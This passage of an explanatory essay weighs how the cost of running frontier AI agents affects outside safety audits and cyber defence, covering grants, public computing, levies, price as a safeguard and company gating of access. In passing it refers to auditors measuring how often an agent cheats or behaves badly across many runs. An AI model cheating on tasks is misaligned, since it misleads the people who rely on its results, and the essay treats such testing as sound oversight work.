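Someone who spreads the money evenly over a year of 13-fold falls, always using the cheapest agent as good as Fable 5.2, gets

376.8 × (13 − 1) / ln 13 ≈ 1,760 tasks

Waiting suits a scientist with a fixed problem but not a defender, and OpenAI wants recipients to use its $1 billion within six months.

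An auditor who saw no bad behaviour in 376 runs could rule out rates above about 1 in 125. In a year, the grant could pay for almost 4,900 runs of an agent as good as Fable 5.2, but only 125 of the newest agent, enough to rule out only rates above 1 in 42. A grant for a fixed number of runs on whichever model is newest would protect auditors better, because the company giving it would bear the risk of rising costs.

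### Public computing

Governments mostly give researchers time on AI chips, which can run open-weight models but not Claude or GPT. The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers in the United States apply with a proposal, and by 2025 the pilot had supported several hundred projects. It also passes on some credits from companies. At the launch, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects that included AI safety and evaluation.

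In the UK, researchers can apply for free time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge. The EU has set up AI Factories around its public supercomputers, where researchers, start-ups and small companies can apply for free time.

An award of 5,000 chip-hours, for example, would keep eight chips running for 26 days. If each chip had 96 gigabytes of memory, the eight could hold the smallest version of Amazon's open-weight model Ergo. That could help a safety researcher retrain a model or study its parameters without a company's approval, but it wouldn't help them measure how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

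### Reserving capacity

Even a researcher with a large grant may not be able to spend it fast enough, because 3,000 runs with Fable 5.2 would take ten agents about nine days. A provider could guarantee outside testers that much capacity before each major release. This would cost the provider about $20,000 when chips are idle, but up to $80,000 in lost sales when they are scarce.

Testers who can wait could run their agents at night, when demand may be lower. A hospital under attack couldn't wait, so emergency reserves would have to be available immediately. Companies could pay for them themselves or sell them to a public body.

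### What would new rules change?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would require outside testing of frontier models and place evaluators inside the companies that build them. Evaluators such as METR now work inside Anthropic only as long as the company lets them. A law could give them a right to stay, but it wouldn't make agents cheaper for other users.

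Companies could pay for this through a levy, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was judging. A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would raise $1.7 million, enough to cover the labour for about 13 assessments like METR's in the autumn. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because testing rules cost small developers a larger share of their income. But lawmakers could exempt companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

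The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, would probably change less. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines. If a company turned an auditor away, the auditor could hardly use that wording to demand access. Google and Meta didn't sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

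Governments could also pay for a basic agent for everyone. Sharp and colleagues suggest "public-good agents" that fill in forms and look for benefits people are entitled to, which would matter even more if governments redesigned public services around agents. Ten tasks a month for a million people would cost about $113 million a year with GPT-6.2 Sol, at 94 cents a task, or about $17 million with Muse Ember, at 14 cents. Many more people would have a usable agent, but the gap between that agent and the best one would remain.

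Requiring developers to publish evaluation costs would be the cheapest of these rules. Gundlach and colleagues have asked evaluators to report what their tests cost. A law could require developers to do the same and to state the number of runs and the spending limit for each safety result. Developers already have most of this information in their billing records. With these figures, a university group could estimate the cost of repeating a test before applying for a grant, and readers could see whether a model passed ten runs or 3,000.

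### Is a high price a useful safeguard?

High prices might do some good by keeping dangerous abilities from most people. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives one basis for this argument. If an AI system needs heavy computing at every use to be capable, releasing or stealing its weights matters less, because whoever has them must still pay to run it. The first systems as capable as people would also change the world more slowly if each copy cost a lot to run. Ord was describing possible effects of using more computing to run models, not recommending high prices. He also warned that this greater use would undermine rules that regulate models based on how much computing went into training them.

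Falling prices limit how long this protection lasts. An attack that costs $100,000 today would cost $1,000 in about 22 months if prices fell 13-fold a year, or in about 34 months if they fell 5-fold a year. The delay helps if defenders use it to make repairs, but many can't afford the same agent either.

Price is also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. A criminal who expects to make $50,000 from a flaw can justify spending $20,000 to find it, and some governments can spend far more. A volunteer who finds the same flaw often earns nothing. The following example uses invented numbers for 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers who all want the same agent.

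| Restriction | Defenders with access | Attackers with access | Defenders per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| A price that 10% of defenders and 40% of attackers can pay | 1,000 | 40 | 25 |
| An identity check that 80% of defenders and 10% of attackers pass | 8,000 | 10 | 800 |

The high price excludes 60 attackers but 9,000 defenders. Whether that makes people safer depends on the kind of harm. In software security, defenders can repair flaws before attackers exploit them, so losing that many defenders could easily do more damage than the excluded attackers would have. If one attacker could start an epidemic and there was no quick defence, the number of attackers would matter much more than the ratio of defenders to attackers. A high price might then stop an attacker who has little money and no way to profit from the attack.

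Even then, an identity check works better in the example, as long as a company controls the model. Nobody can impose such a check on everyone who downloads an open-weight model, so the cost of running it is one of the few barriers left. That barrier is low for Ergo, which can do the hypothetical 50-step task for about 50 cents.

### What power does gating give the companies?

AI companies now help decide which security firms can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also sells its own scanning product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos. Other security firms need separate approval for each product they want to build on Mythos, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model. That restriction has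 a safety reason, but it also limits Anthropic's competitors.

The companies need some discretion over whom to approve, because a mistake could give an attacker a powerful model. Suppose one approved member in 1,000 is malicious or loses control of an account. A programme with 200 members would probably have none of these, while one with 200,000 would have about 200. Physical security keys and monitoring reduce that risk, but monitoring usually requires Anthropic to keep records of members' work, which may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

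Anthropic's rules for approval are fairly clear by the standards of a private company. It publishes the evidence it wants and its target times for decisions, and it lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. But Anthropic also judges the reapplications, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In October, Anthropic said that it also considers the legal environment an organisation works in, so an honest researcher could be rejected because of where they live. It also said that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

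Governments also help decide who gets access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. After the June export controls cut off access to Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it had restored it for some US organisations with the government's approval. A foreign hospital or power company that relied on the model would have had no control over either decision.

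Defenders outside these programmes may be worse off than before if others use the models to find flaws in their software. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access gives large companies a head start but leaves independent maintainers to deal with automated discovery tools. Maintainers can now apply to Defense Access and Daybreak Blue as individuals, which partly addresses this criticism. But they still need time to handle the results, and the most permissive tiers aren't open to individuals.

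When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best organisation to run large security projects like it. Such a body could set common criteria, hear appeals and let a maintainer apply once for models from several companies. A levy on those companies could fund it. It would need the legal power to enforce its decisions, because otherwise any company could refuse an applicant the body had approved.
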